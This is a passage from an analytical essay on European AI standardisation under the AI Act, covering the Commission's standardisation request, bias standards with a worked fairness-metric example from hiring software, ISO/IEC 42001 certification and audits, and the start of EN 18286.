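The Commission signed the new decision on 23 June 2025 and set a deadline of 31 August 2025 for all the standards and the final report. CEN and CENELEC had two months from notification to submit an updated work programme, so the plan could arrive about a week before the work was due. They missed the 31 August deadline. The decision expires on 28 February 2027, a year later than its predecessor would have. As of December 2026, most of the standards are unfinished. A harmonised standard must by definition be based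 on a Commission request, so the Commission will probably have to extend this decision or replace it again.

CEN and CENELEC must report every three months, twice as often as before, although the European Commission still gave the interval as six months in its reply to the Ombudsman. The two bodies must explain how they involved small firms and societal groups, how they ensured that the standards conform to EU law on fundamental rights and data protection, and how they took account of the work of the telecommunications body ETSI. They must also give evidence of their best efforts to achieve the Act's aims for standardisation.

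An annex sets requirements for the standards. Where applicable, they must contain "objectively verifiable criteria" and methods for checking them, both of which ALTAI lacked. A standard must separate the clauses a provider needs for legal compliance from the rest, and must state which legal requirements it leaves uncovered. The annex also gives instructions on particular subjects. For accuracy, which here means a system's capability to perform its task, the standard must require providers to select suitable metrics, declare them and measure them reliably. Where justified, the standards should also supply metrics for specific kinds of system.

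The instructions on fundamental rights are much less detailed. The standards must help to eliminate or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that arise from the design and development of a system in view of its intended purpose. CEN and CENELEC must "gather relevant expertise" on fundamental rights and data protection. The request does not specify how to measure interference with a right, or how a committee should weigh one right against another. In its draft of January 2025, the European Commission acknowledged that nobody had previously developed detailed technical specifications of this kind, including test methods, for risks to fundamental rights.

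The wording also limits what the standards can address. They clearly cover hiring software whose design leads it to rank women too low. But if an employer uses sound software to screen out union members, the cause is mainly the employer's conduct, and a standard for providers can do little beyond addressing foreseeable misuse.

### Did legislators hand over the value choices?

Critics have argued since the first request that standards bodies are the wrong place to settle questions about rights. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) warned that these bodies may have neither the expertise nor the incentive to serve the public interest. The 2023 request said that the public interest "should take a prominent role", but the ICCL found it unclear how the Commission would check this when some participants' business models conflict with the public interest. The 2025 decision omits that sentence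 but includes the reporting duties on stakeholders and fundamental rights.

According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, legislators expect standards to clarify the AI Act's essential requirements, but neither the Act nor the standards are likely to answer the legal and political questions those requirements raise. The institute also found serious barriers to civil society's participation in drafting the standards.

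The European Commission responds that the essential requirements remain in the law and that standards supply only the technical detail. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it accepted responsibility for monitoring the drafting of standards, but said it may not interfere with their technical content as long as the procedure is lawful and the content matches the law.

This describes the legal position correctly. A committee cannot abolish human oversight or decide that discrimination is acceptable. But much of the Act's text relies on words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable". Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. Someone has to decide what these words mean for a given product, and that decision is partly about values. If the hiring software selects 30 per cent of male applicants and 27 per cent of equally qualified women,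 no technical fact determines whether the gap is small enough.

If a standard set a maximum gap, the committee that wrote it would be making the value choice. For accuracy, however, the Joint Research Centre expects standards mainly to give criteria for choosing metrics and thresholds, which would leave each provider to set the figure. If the standards mostly regulate how companies choose, companies will make many of the value choices, and the committee will mainly have decided how well they must document them. Critics of the standards bodies may therefore be paying too much attention to the committees and too little to the companies.

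The Commission's review criteria make the committee's job harder because they rule out both arbitrary choices and interpretation of the law. It seems hard to write a checkable rule on "appropriate" oversight without deciding what "appropriate" means.

Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, take the strongest position, arguing that technical standards cannot certify compliance with fundamental rights at all, because violations depend too much on context and only a judge can establish them. This seems right for individual cases. A woman whom the software rejected can sue under discrimination law even if the provider followed every cited standard, since the presumption of conformity covers only the requirements of the AI Act. Gornet and Maxwell still see a use for standards in encouraging good practice in AI governance. For the rejected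 applicant, the most useful part of a standard might be its record-keeping requirements. If it obliges the provider to keep its test results and its reasons for accepting a three-point gap, her lawyer can request those records and the judge can assess them.

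## Bias: from a technical report to a draft European standard

A provider has to decide what to measure before it can keep test results on bias, and sensible measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same software. In 2021, SC 42 described sources of bias and ways to measure it in a technical report, TR 24027. In 2024, it added TS 12791, a technical specification on treating bias. JTC 21 is now drafting prEN 18283, a European standard with requirements, which went out for public comment in October 2026.

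### Bias and fairness in the technical report

ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups" compared with others. Bias in this sense is often useful. For example, an employer wants hiring software to favour people who can do the job. The report uses the term "unwanted bias" for bias that the system's objectives do not include.

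The report does not define fairness, on the grounds that the concept depends too much on its social and ethical context. It gives two examples of how fairness and bias differ. A university that hires mostly people with relevant qualifications is biased towards them but can still be fair. A policy of rejecting every candidate is unbiased, but qualified candidates would consider it unfair.

Much of the report catalogues sources of unwanted bias in human thinking, data and engineering decisions. Software that favours years of continuous service puts carers at a disadvantage when they return to work, even if its developers never thought about carers. Deleting gender from the data may not help, because other details, such as a person's occupation or the title "Ms", can reveal it. Software can also be unbiased with respect to gender and race separately but still be biased against women of one particular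 race.

The passage on testing comes closest to something an auditor could use. Before testing, an organisation "can" name the relevant demographic characteristics, choose and justify its fairness metrics, and set the largest difference between groups it will allow, called "delta". A system then counts as sufficiently fair if the measured differences are within "a sufficiently small delta". SC 42 gave no figure for delta, and a technical report cannot require anyone to record these choices. A company can therefore pick its metric after seeing the results, or keep no record of the choice, without contradicting the report.

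### Four fairness measures and 200 applicants

Let Ŷ = 1 if the hiring software selects an applicant and Ŷ = 0 if it rejects them. Let Y = 1 if the applicant is qualified and Y = 0 if not, and let A be the applicant's group. Then P(Ŷ=1 | A=a) is the probability that the software selects an applicant from group a.

- Demographic parity means that the software selects the same share of each group: P(Ŷ=1 | A=a) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=b).
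- Equality of opportunity means that it selects the same share of the qualified applicants in each group, so that the true positive rates match: P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=a) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=b).
- Equalized odds means that it also selects the same share of the unqualified applicants, so that the false positive rates match too: P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, A=a) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, A=b) for both y = 1 and y = 0.
- Predictive parity means that a selected applicant is equally likely to be qualified in each group, so that precision matches: P(Y=1 | Ŷ=1, A=a) = P(Y=1 | Ŷ=1, A=b).

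TR 24027 contains formulas for the first three but has no section on predictive parity. Napolitano (2026) includes this definition in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* and points out that software cannot satisfy all such definitions at once when the groups have different underlying rates. The following invented figures show why.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
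| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and selected | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified and selected | 10 | 16 |
| True positive rate | 40/50 = 0.80 | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 0.20 | 16/80 = 0.20 |
| Selection rate | 50/100 = 0.50 | 32/100 = 0.32 |
| Precision | 40/50 = 0.80 | 16/32 = 0.50 |

The software satisfies equality of opportunity and equalized odds exactly. It fails demographic parity, since the ratio of the two selection rates (the "impact ratio" in New York's audits of hiring tools) is 0.32/0.50 = 0.64. It also fails predictive parity, because four out of five people selected from group A are qualified but only half of those selected from group B.

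This follows from arithmetic, not a programming mistake. Let p be the share of a group that is qualified, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. The selection rate is t·p + f·(1 − p), and precision is t·p divided by the selection rate. If t and f are the same for both groups but p differs, the selection rates must differ unless t = f, in which case the software is no better than a lottery at picking qualified people. Precision must also differ, unless the software never selects an unqualified person or never selects a qualified one.

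The provider could correct either failure, but doing so would worsen other measures. To reach demographic parity without changing its results for group A, the software would have to select 50 people from group B, which has only 20 qualified applicants. Even if it selected all 20, the other 30 would be unqualified. Precision for group B would fall to 0.40, and its false positive rate would rise to 0.375. To reach predictive parity, the software could select the same 16 qualified people from group B and only 4 unqualified ones. But an unqualified applicant from group A would then be four times as likely to be selected as one from group B, and the ratio of selection rates would drop from 0.64 to 0.40.

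People also have different reasons to care about each measure. A qualified applicant from group B has most to gain from a high true positive rate, while an employer who pays for interviews will probably care about precision. Someone concerned that group B is largely shut out of a profession will care most about the selection rate.

All of these measures except demographic parity also depend on who counts as qualified. ISO/IEC warns in the technical report that developers often lack the true label and use a substitute, which can itself be biased. Suppose the label comes from managers' past ratings, and 20 of the 80 group B applicants rated unqualified could in fact do the job. If the software selects these 20 at the same rate as others with that rating, it picks 4 of them. It then selects only 20 of the 40 truly qualified applicants in group B, a true positive rate of 0.50. The test report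 would still show 0.80 for both groups.

### TS 12791 and adoption in Europe

The final draft of the technical specification, ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), builds on the types of bias in TR 24027 and focuses on treating them. It covers only machine learning systems that sort cases into classes or predict a number, such as a suitability score. A chatbot that interviews applicants would be outside its scope, at least for the conversation itself.

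The specification covers a system's life cycle from first plans to disposal. Its clauses address tasks such as identifying stakeholders, buying in components, choosing data sources, setting acceptance criteria, checking how people labelled the data, and testing both the data and the running system. It also defines an "at-risk group" as stakeholders whom unwanted bias can harm, and notes that such groups can arise where other groups overlap.

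TS 12791 combines guidance with requirements. Its introduction refers to "good practises" that can help an organisation, but its normative references include ISO standards on data quality processes and test documentation. A normative reference makes at least part of the cited document a requirement, so a company claiming conformity would presumably have to document its tests in a prescribed way. The specification's techniques are meant to be "agnostic of context", so a universal limit on differences between groups would fit it badly.

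The European bodies adopted the technical report in 2023, and BSI (2023), the British standards body, lists the European edition as identical to the original. ISO/IEC published the specification in October 2024. The European bodies processed it in parallel with ISO, and CEN-CENELEC (2024) released the European edition on 12 November. BSI also lists this edition as identical to the international one.

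Adoption gave both texts a European number but no legal effect under the AI Act. The Estonian catalogue entry for the technical report, CEN-CENELEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2023), lists no associated directive or regulation. Davis and Schmidt (2025) point out in *Standardised bias?* that the specification is not a full standard, and that both it and JTC 21's own technical report on data governance avoid directly addressing the disputed nature of bias.

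Adopting international text unchanged can also introduce advice that fits EU law poorly. TR 24027 describes hiring software that favours one gender to make up for its historical underrepresentation in a profession, as an example of bias with a positive effect. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a German rule that gave women automatic priority over equally qualified men in fields where women were underrepresented. EU law allows some positive action, but an employer that copied the ISO/IEC example could break the law. According to Davis and Schmidt, the Commission's draft request of January 2025 set clearer limits on references to other standards, partly to prevent uncritical adoption of ISO material that may conflict with the AI Act.

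### What prEN 18283 would require

The European project began in November 2024, according to the German standards body DIN's project page, *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026). The project's scope covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system, and bias resulting from the algorithm's design. Unlike the scope of TS 12791, it is not explicitly limited to classification and regression.

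According to Napolitano, the draft requires a provider to first identify which groups are at risk, starting from the grounds of discrimination in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The provider must select a metric for each risk and justify the choice, and it must set its error tolerances before testing. The results of this work go into a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation.

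SC 42 described almost the same sequence in 2021, using the verb "can". JTC 21 has made it a duty, supplied a starting list of groups and added a document that an auditor can ask to see. The long list in Article 21 includes sex, ethnic origin, disability and age, but also property, birth and political opinion, and a maker of hiring software will rarely have data on those last three.

An auditor could check whether the provider covered the relevant groups, when it set the tolerance, and whether the product on sale stayed within it. But two companies with identical software could both measure correctly, and have respectable reasons for their choice of metric, yet one could pass and the other fail. Suppose the provider of the software in the example chooses equality of opportunity because it wants qualified people to have the same chance in both groups. It sets a tolerance of 0.05, measures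 a gap of zero and passes. A competitor chooses demographic parity because managers' past ratings seem unreliable. It sets a minimum ratio of 0.80, measures 0.64 and fails.

A duty to measure therefore leaves open which measure should govern the decision to release the product. According to Napolitano, the draft acknowledges that providers cannot optimise all the metrics at once. The provider makes the choice, so the outcome depends heavily on how strictly an auditor reads the word "justify". If the auditor accepts any coherent paragraph, a company can choose the measure that suits its product. Fixing the tolerance before testing makes this harder, though a developer who has experimented with a prototype will already have a good idea of which test it would pass.

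JTC 21 could narrow the choice by prescribing measures for particular uses. It could, for example, require providers of hiring software to report selection rates along with whatever metric they prefer. A provider could then not leave the 0.64 out of the file, although the standard would still not settle which measure is fairest. Davis and Schmidt warn that a vague standard would give little guidance, while a prescriptive one might not suit the variety of AI systems and social values.

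According to Napolitano, the draft requires a provider to show that its system is acceptable rather than presume so until someone proves otherwise. This is stricter than it may sound. In the example, the software found 16 of the 20 qualified people in group B. With so few people, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true positive rate runs from about 0.58 to 0.92. If the provider only had to look for a statistically significant difference between the groups, it would find none and could stop there. If it had to show that the difference was below 0.05, it would need several hundred qualified applicants from each group.

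The draft requires testing of the data and the system's output, but Napolitano reports that it only recommends testing real-world outcomes. For hiring software, the output is the list of people it selects, and the outcome is who gets the job. If recruiters skip most of the names on that list from one group, the provider's mandatory tests will not detect it.

### The companion standard on datasets

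The same JTC 21 working group is drafting prEN 18284 on the quality and governance of datasets, and Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the two drafts together under data governance. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, by the working group's convenor, Davenport, outlines the June 2025 version of prEN 18284. That version covers raw data, annotations, the release and maintenance of datasets, and their use in AI, including the independence of test data. It refers readers to the bias standard for removing bias from data and annotations. A provider will probably need both standards, since prEN 18284 deals with the dataset as a whole and the bias standard deals with outcomes for different groups.

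Comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to each one. For ethnicity, religion or disability, this means handling data that has special protection under EU law. As adopted in 2024, Article 10 of the AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, but only where this was strictly necessary and other data would not be sufficient. Davenport asked how anyone could standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary" and said that help would be welcome.

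prEN 18283 is still a draft with no legal effect. DIN lists an English version dated November 2026. Public enquiries normally last about three months, so comments may still be arriving in early 2027, and the formal vote, the Commission's review and citation all come after that.

### Bias "unwanted" by the provider

DIN's published scope for prEN 18283 includes any bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", judged by how they specified the system. The word "unwanted" comes from the ISO/IEC documents, where it separates harmful bias from the kind a classifier needs. Using it in a standard meant to support a law is open to the objection that discrimination law does not depend on what providers and deployers want. For example, an employer may prefer people with unbroken careers, and the provider may write this preference into the specification. The preference would still disadvantage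 carers, most of whom are women, and could amount to indirect sex discrimination.

Facebook's delivery of job advertisements is a real case of this kind. Global Witness, a campaign group, placed advertisements that did not target either gender. Napolitano reports that in France, women made up 93 per cent of the people who saw the advertisement for preschool teachers and 6 per cent of those who saw the one for mechanics. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that the algorithm's delivery of job advertisements was discriminatory. The French equalities regulator reached the same conclusion in October, even though Meta, which owns Facebook, had argued that its algorithms simply aim to reach the people most interested, like a sports brand that advertises in a sports magazine. On that account, the skew was a by-product of what Meta wanted the system to do.

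A drafter could reply that the scope "includes" unwanted bias, so it covers other bias too, and that the words "in the context of the AI Act" tie the phrase to the law. The requirements Napolitano describes support this reply, because a provider must start from the groups in the Charter regardless of its own preferences.

This makes the wording less dangerous than it looks in isolation. But the provider still identifies the risks, and if it regards unbroken service as a legitimate job requirement, it may leave carers out of the bias profile. The simplest remedy would be to add a sentence stating that the standard covers bias likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, whatever the specification says.

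### What Article 10 and discrimination law add

Article 10 supports the objection, because its duty to examine datasets for bias depends on possible harm to people and unlawful discrimination, not on anyone's intentions. Davis and Schmidt note that the Commission's 2023 request for standards also named "potential for proxy discrimination", which occurs, for example, when career breaks stand in for gender. If the final standard left out biases that companies are content with, it would cover only part of Article 10, and the presumption of conformity would extend only to that part.

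Article 10 is also limited because it deals with datasets. The software in the example could have learned from accurate and complete data and still produced a ratio of 0.64. According to *It's complicated* (2025), a study of fairness rules in the AI Act, the Act's requirements for input data and for monitoring output are often inconsistent. prEN 18283 would cover output as well, so it would address bias that can occur even when the data is clean.

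Under the EU's equality directives, indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral practice puts members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. If groups A and B were men and women, a rejected woman's lawyer would probably begin with the selection rates, 0.50 and 0.32. The employer might respond that the true positive rates are equal, so the software finds qualified people equally well in both groups. Her lawyer could then challenge the managers' ratings used to define "qualified", or show that another product achieves the same aim with less disadvantage to women.

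A court can therefore consider several fairness measures at different stages of the same case, while a provider preparing a release test has to choose one or a few in advance. The directives also set no general ratio below which a disadvantage becomes unlawful. Equinet's *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025), a guide by the European network of equality bodies, lists ambiguous thresholds and the use of statistical evidence in court among the open challenges. (Equinet also has liaison status with CEN-CENELEC, so it can take part in the drafting, as University of Birmingham's *How can we guard against AI-generated discrimination?* (2024) notes.)

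The bias profile could be useful evidence in such a case, but Napolitano points out that only providers and authorities see it, and that people have no right to know in advance which fairness objective a provider has chosen. Equality bodies may be able to obtain the technical documentation under the AI Act, but they will usually need a reason to request it. In the Facebook case, Global Witness supplied that reason by buying advertisements and counting who saw them. A rejected applicant sees only her own result, so she cannot compare selection rates.

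## ISO/IEC 42001: certifying an organisation's management of AI

A company can get a certificate for its work on AI without waiting for the European bias standard. In December 2023 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and processes an organisation uses to direct its work on AI. Unlike the technical reports on ethics and bias, which SC 42 also prepared, the standard states requirements with "shall". Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can apply it, and an independent certifier can check whether the organisation meets the requirements.

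### Clauses, controls and the statement of applicability

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) reproduces the international text unchanged. Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which have the same structure as ISO's other management system standards, such as those on quality and information security.

Under clause 4, the maker of the hiring software would decide which parts of the company the system covers and which expectations of customers, applicants and regulators it will address. Under clause 5, top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. In planning under clause 6, the company sets criteria for acceptable risk, assesses its risks, decides how to treat them, and defines a process for assessing effects on people. Clause 7 covers resources, competence and records. The company then carries out its plans under clause 8, monitors the results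 and audits itself under clause 9, and corrects what went wrong under clause 10.

Many of these requirements oblige a company to consider a question without prescribing the answer. For example, it must determine whether climate change is a relevant issue. A company that considers the question and concludes that climate change is not relevant has met the requirement.

Annex A adds 38 controls, which are measures for changing or containing a risk. They fall into nine groups.

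| Group in Annex A | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Document a policy for developing or using AI |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Set up a process for reporting concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Document the data an AI system uses |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess and document effects on individuals and groups |
| System life cycle | 9 | Define how to verify and validate a system |
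| Data | 5 | Set data quality requirements and ensure that the data meet them |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | Give people a way to report adverse impacts |
| Use of AI | 3 | Ensure that people use a system as intended |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Allocate responsibilities between the parties |

The controls use the verb "shall", but companies do not have to adopt all of them and can design their own. A company uses its risk assessment to determine which controls it needs, then compares its choice with Annex A to make sure it has missed nothing necessary. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. For example, the maker of the hiring software might leave out the control on acquiring data because it buys a finished model from a supplier. An auditor who discovers that the company also trains the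 model on its customers' old job applications could reject that justification.

Annex B gives guidance on how to implement each control, using the verb "should". A company does not have to explain in its statement of applicability why it ignored any of this guidance. Much of the standard's material on fairness and human rights is in Annex B, as examples of what an impact assessment can cover.

### From a promise to applicants to audit evidence

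The provisions on affected people go well beyond the 2022 ethics report, whose advice was almost all optional. Clause 6 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to define a process for assessing what its AI systems could do to individuals, groups and societies. Clause 8 requires it to carry out these assessments at planned intervals or when someone proposes a significant change. Because both requirements are in the main clauses, an organisation cannot exclude them through its statement of applicability.

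The maker of the hiring software might promise in its AI policy not to put any applicant at an unfair disadvantage. An auditor can do little with that promise alone, but the company must also assess the consequences of the software's intended use and foreseeable misuse, considering the technical and social context and the countries where customers use it. The assessment might show that the software ranks people with career breaks too low, and that busy recruiters will probably never open the bottom half of the list.

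The company must consider this finding in its risk assessment and decide what to do about it. It might test the rankings of people with career breaks before each release and give applicants an address for complaints, which would implement one of the controls in Annex A. Designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept any remaining risk.

The auditor can ask for the dated assessment, the matching entry in the risk assessment, the test results, the managers' approval, and the complaints with the company's replies. If the company significantly changed the software for version 3 but assessed only version 2, it has not met clause 8.

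The company still makes the most important decisions. It sets the criteria for acceptable risk, so its managers could decide that a moderate disadvantage for people with career breaks is acceptable. It also has considerable freedom in choosing whom to consult. Annex B recommends consulting experts "where necessary" and gives researchers, subject matter experts and users as examples. The users of hiring software are recruiters, so a company could follow this advice without speaking to any applicants. By contrast, a team working to IEEE 7000 would have to find out what the affected people hope for and fear.

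ISO/IEC 42001, a certifiable standard, mentions the ethics report TR 24368 only as further reading, in a note to its guidance on societal impacts.

### Guidance for the assessment and rules for the certifier

ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the method of impact assessment largely to the organisation. In May 2025, ISO/IEC published guidance on such assessments as ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025). It covers directly affected people, other interested parties, benefits and harms, system failures, foreseeable misuse, and measures in response. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025) also includes a taxonomy of harms and benefits and an assessment template.

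ISO/IEC 42005 contains only guidance, but it can be audited indirectly. ISO/IEC 42001 auditors must confirm that a company follows its own procedures, so they can object if the maker of the hiring software adopts the ISO/IEC 42005 template as its procedure and then leaves half of it blank.

Certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 added requirements specific to AI in July 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). For the first 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001 appeared, certifiers therefore had no published international standard on the AI expertise their auditors needed.

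Many of the new rules concern independence. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection" or "assessment". It may offer public training courses if they contain only generic information.

Each auditor needs at least four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI. Auditors also need 24 hours of relevant training and previous experience of auditing management systems. One year of AI experience is rather little for judging whether a company has overlooked a serious risk in a complex system, though the team must be competent for the job and may bring in technical experts. A team leader normally needs experience of three AI management audits, but through 2027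 three information security audits can count instead.

ISO/IEC 42006 also gives TR 24027, the technical report on bias, a modest official role. An audit team must collectively know about AI bias, and the standard lists TR 24027 among the documents its members should be familiar with. An auditor who has read it is more likely to ask why a company chose a particular fairness measure.

### How an audit works

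Before a certifier can offer accredited certificates, an accreditation body has to assess it. India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB) uses a long checklist for the document review, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The certifier has to show where its manuals address each requirement of ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006, and NABCB's assessors record whether it complies.

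The client then applies to the certifier and proposes a scope. NSAI, the Irish standards body, which also certifies companies, plans the audit time from the number of employees involved in the AI life cycle, then adjusts for factors such as regulated sectors, sensitive uses and complex systems. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* estimates five auditor days for a team of one to ten people who develop AI systems. In five days, an auditor can read documents, interview staff and follow several decisions through the records, but cannot examine every decision the team has made.

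Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client will withhold any information as confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier concludes that it cannot audit the system adequately without this material, the audit cannot take place until the client grants access.

In stage 1, the auditors study the design of the management system. They read the AI policy, the risk assessment and the other required documents, and assess whether the client is ready for a full audit. The certifier reviews their report before deciding whether to proceed. For the hiring software, the auditors might notice that the company has a good procedure for impact assessments but has never used it. The company could correct this before stage 2.

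In stage 2, the auditors check whether the company does what its documents describe. They interview staff, observe work and sample records. They might pick three releases of the hiring software and ask for the impact assessment and test results for each. The certifier must include a disclaimer in the report that the audit relied on a sample, and the auditors must tell the client in the closing meeting that sampling introduces uncertainty.

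A failure to meet a requirement is a nonconformity. The auditors must record which requirement the client failed to meet and the evidence, but may not suggest a cause or a solution, since that would be consultancy. They would probably record a minor nonconformity if one of the three releases lacked an impact assessment, and a major one if all three did.

If the audit finds a minor nonconformity, the certifier can grant the certificate once it has accepted the client's plan to correct it. If the nonconformity is major, the certifier must first verify the correction. If it cannot verify the correction within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat that stage. The person who decides on the certificate must not have taken part in the audit.

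A certification cycle normally lasts three years. The certifier carries out surveillance audits in the first and second years and a recertification audit in the third, before the certificate expires. The first surveillance audit takes place within 12 months of the certification decision. The client must report major changes without delay, for example if another company buys it or it reorganises its management system. The certifier depends heavily on these reports between audits.

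### Who holds certificates, and for what

Konfirmity's *ISO 42001*, a compliance vendor's guide, lists AWS, Anthropic and Microsoft as certificate holders and puts the typical cost at $20,000 to $60,000. Buyers cannot tell from a company's name alone which of its products, teams or activities the auditors examined.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies only to the management of AI within its stated scope. Under the standard, "organization" can mean just the part of a larger company that falls within that scope, and "top management" then means the people who run that part. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants and a chatbot for interviewing them can have its management of the ranking software certified and leave the chatbot out. It could then truthfully advertise an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on the chatbot's sales page, although many readers would wrongly assume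 that the certificate covered the chatbot.

A company may also have several roles, such as developing one AI system and only using another, and the audit programme must identify these roles. A certificate that covers only how a bank uses AI in its offices is not evidence of how it develops credit scoring models.

ISO/IEC 42006 limits how narrowly a company can define the scope of its certification. The certifier must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. It must also check that the company has assessed the risks where the system depends on outside services. The maker of the hiring software could exclude the chatbot but would struggle to exclude the testing of the ranking software.

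The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability, the company's list of controls, that it is based on, so a careful buyer can ask for that document too. But the certifier must keep most client information confidential, and the company decides which interested parties may see the statement, so a rejected applicant might see only a logo.

### What a management certificate is worth

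Every certificate must state that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services. The maker of the hiring software may not use its management certificate to label the software as certified, because the auditors have not tested it.

The company must define how it will verify its software and must meet "appropriate requirements" before deployment, but it chooses those requirements itself. As under the draft bias standard, two companies could therefore release identical software, and auditors would record a nonconformity only against the one that had chosen a fairness measure the software fails.

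A well-chosen control can also fail. According to a note in ISO/IEC 42001, controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". Auditors must evaluate whether the management system is effective and has achieved its objectives. They should therefore notice if the company keeps missing its own targets, but they are less likely to notice a harm that neither the company nor its customers thought to measure.

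The certificate is still worth having because a company must assign responsibility for AI, assess its effects on people and keep records of both to get one. An external auditor checks at least some of this work every year. If nobody checked, a company under commercial pressure could easily stop doing impact assessments without outsiders knowing.

A management certificate is also better suited than a product certificate to software that changes often. Digicust's certificate from IEEE applies to a single version of its product, and a developer that releases a new version every month could hardly wait a year for each assessment. A management system covers the process that every new version must go through. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a product certification scheme can also use the results of a management audit to avoid duplicate checks.

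Certification can also cover organisations that only use AI, such as an employer that buys the hiring software, while Article 17 of the AI Act applies to providers. It gives buyers a common basis for comparing suppliers, and Colorado's 2024 AI law named ISO/IEC 42001 as a benchmark for risk management. NSAI, which sells certification, promotes it as a sign of a "proactive, structured and accountable approach to AI". "Structured and accountable" fairly describes what a competent audit can establish.

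### Why the Commission found it unsuitable for Article 17

The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it had assessed ISO/IEC 42001, which looked like an obvious candidate for the standard supporting Article 17 of the AI Act, on quality management, and found it unsuitable. It cited "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and a difference in the overall objective of the two management systems. *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, by the Substack author adamleonsmith, reports that the Commission's AI Office indicated as early as May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the final Act.

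ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be positive or negative. An organisation has to identify risks that help or hinder its AI objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and its rules for high-risk systems deal with harm to health, safety and fundamental rights.

Suppose the maker of the hiring software faces two possible events, each with a probability of one in ten. In the first, its largest customer cancels a contract worth €2 million. In the second, the software wrongly rejects 50 qualified applicants, who never find out why, so the company loses nothing. Under ISO/IEC 42001, both are risks. The company must assess the consequences for the applicants, but it ranks the two events by its own criteria and could prioritise saving the contract. Under the AI Act, only the second event is a relevant risk,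 and the company must reduce it to an acceptable level even if doing so brings no commercial benefit.

The objectives differ in a similar way. ISO/IEC 42001 is meant to help an organisation use AI responsibly while pursuing its own objectives and meeting the requirements that apply to it. The management system required by Article 17 must ensure that the provider complies with the AI Act.

A company could narrow this gap voluntarily. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation adopt a definition of risk suited to its sector, including one from product safety. The maker of the hiring software could therefore treat only harm to people as a risk and give the applicants priority. But a presumption of conformity would benefit every company that followed the standard, including those that ranked the contract first. The Commission was right not to base a legal presumption on a standard that leaves this choice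 to companies.

Much of the work towards an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is still useful for complying with Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft standard written for that article, reused with few changes the international standard's text on correcting nonconformities. But its clause on a strategy for regulatory compliance had no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001.

CEN and CENELEC also adopted ISO/IEC 42001 itself, by a separate route. CEN approved it without modification on 13 March 2026 as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, according to the European edition, ISO/IEC (2023). National standards bodies had until September to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. ISO/IEC 42006 is going through the same process, and CEN's draft, *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026), was open for public comment from 11 August to 10 October 2026.

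The letters "EN" could mislead buyers who associate them with legal compliance. ETUC made clear in February 2026, while ISO/IEC 42001 was being adopted as an EN, that the standard was not intended to become a harmonised standard under the AI Act. A provider that follows EN ISO/IEC 42001 gains no presumption of conformity, and would have to use EN 18286 for Article 17.

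## EN 18286: the first standard with legal effect under the AI Act

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a quality management system with thirteen elements, including a strategy for regulatory compliance and procedures for reporting serious incidents. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 to turn this list into clauses that a company can follow and an auditor can check. It wrote a new standard because ISO/IEC 42001 differs from the Act in its aims and its concept of risk.

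### A failed enquiry and a formal vote

CEN-CENELEC opened the public enquiry on the draft, prEN 18286, on 30 October 2025. Two weeks earlier, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC had agreed on a faster procedure for the AI Act standards and aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups gave their final comments. A draft that passed the public enquiry would skip the formal vote.

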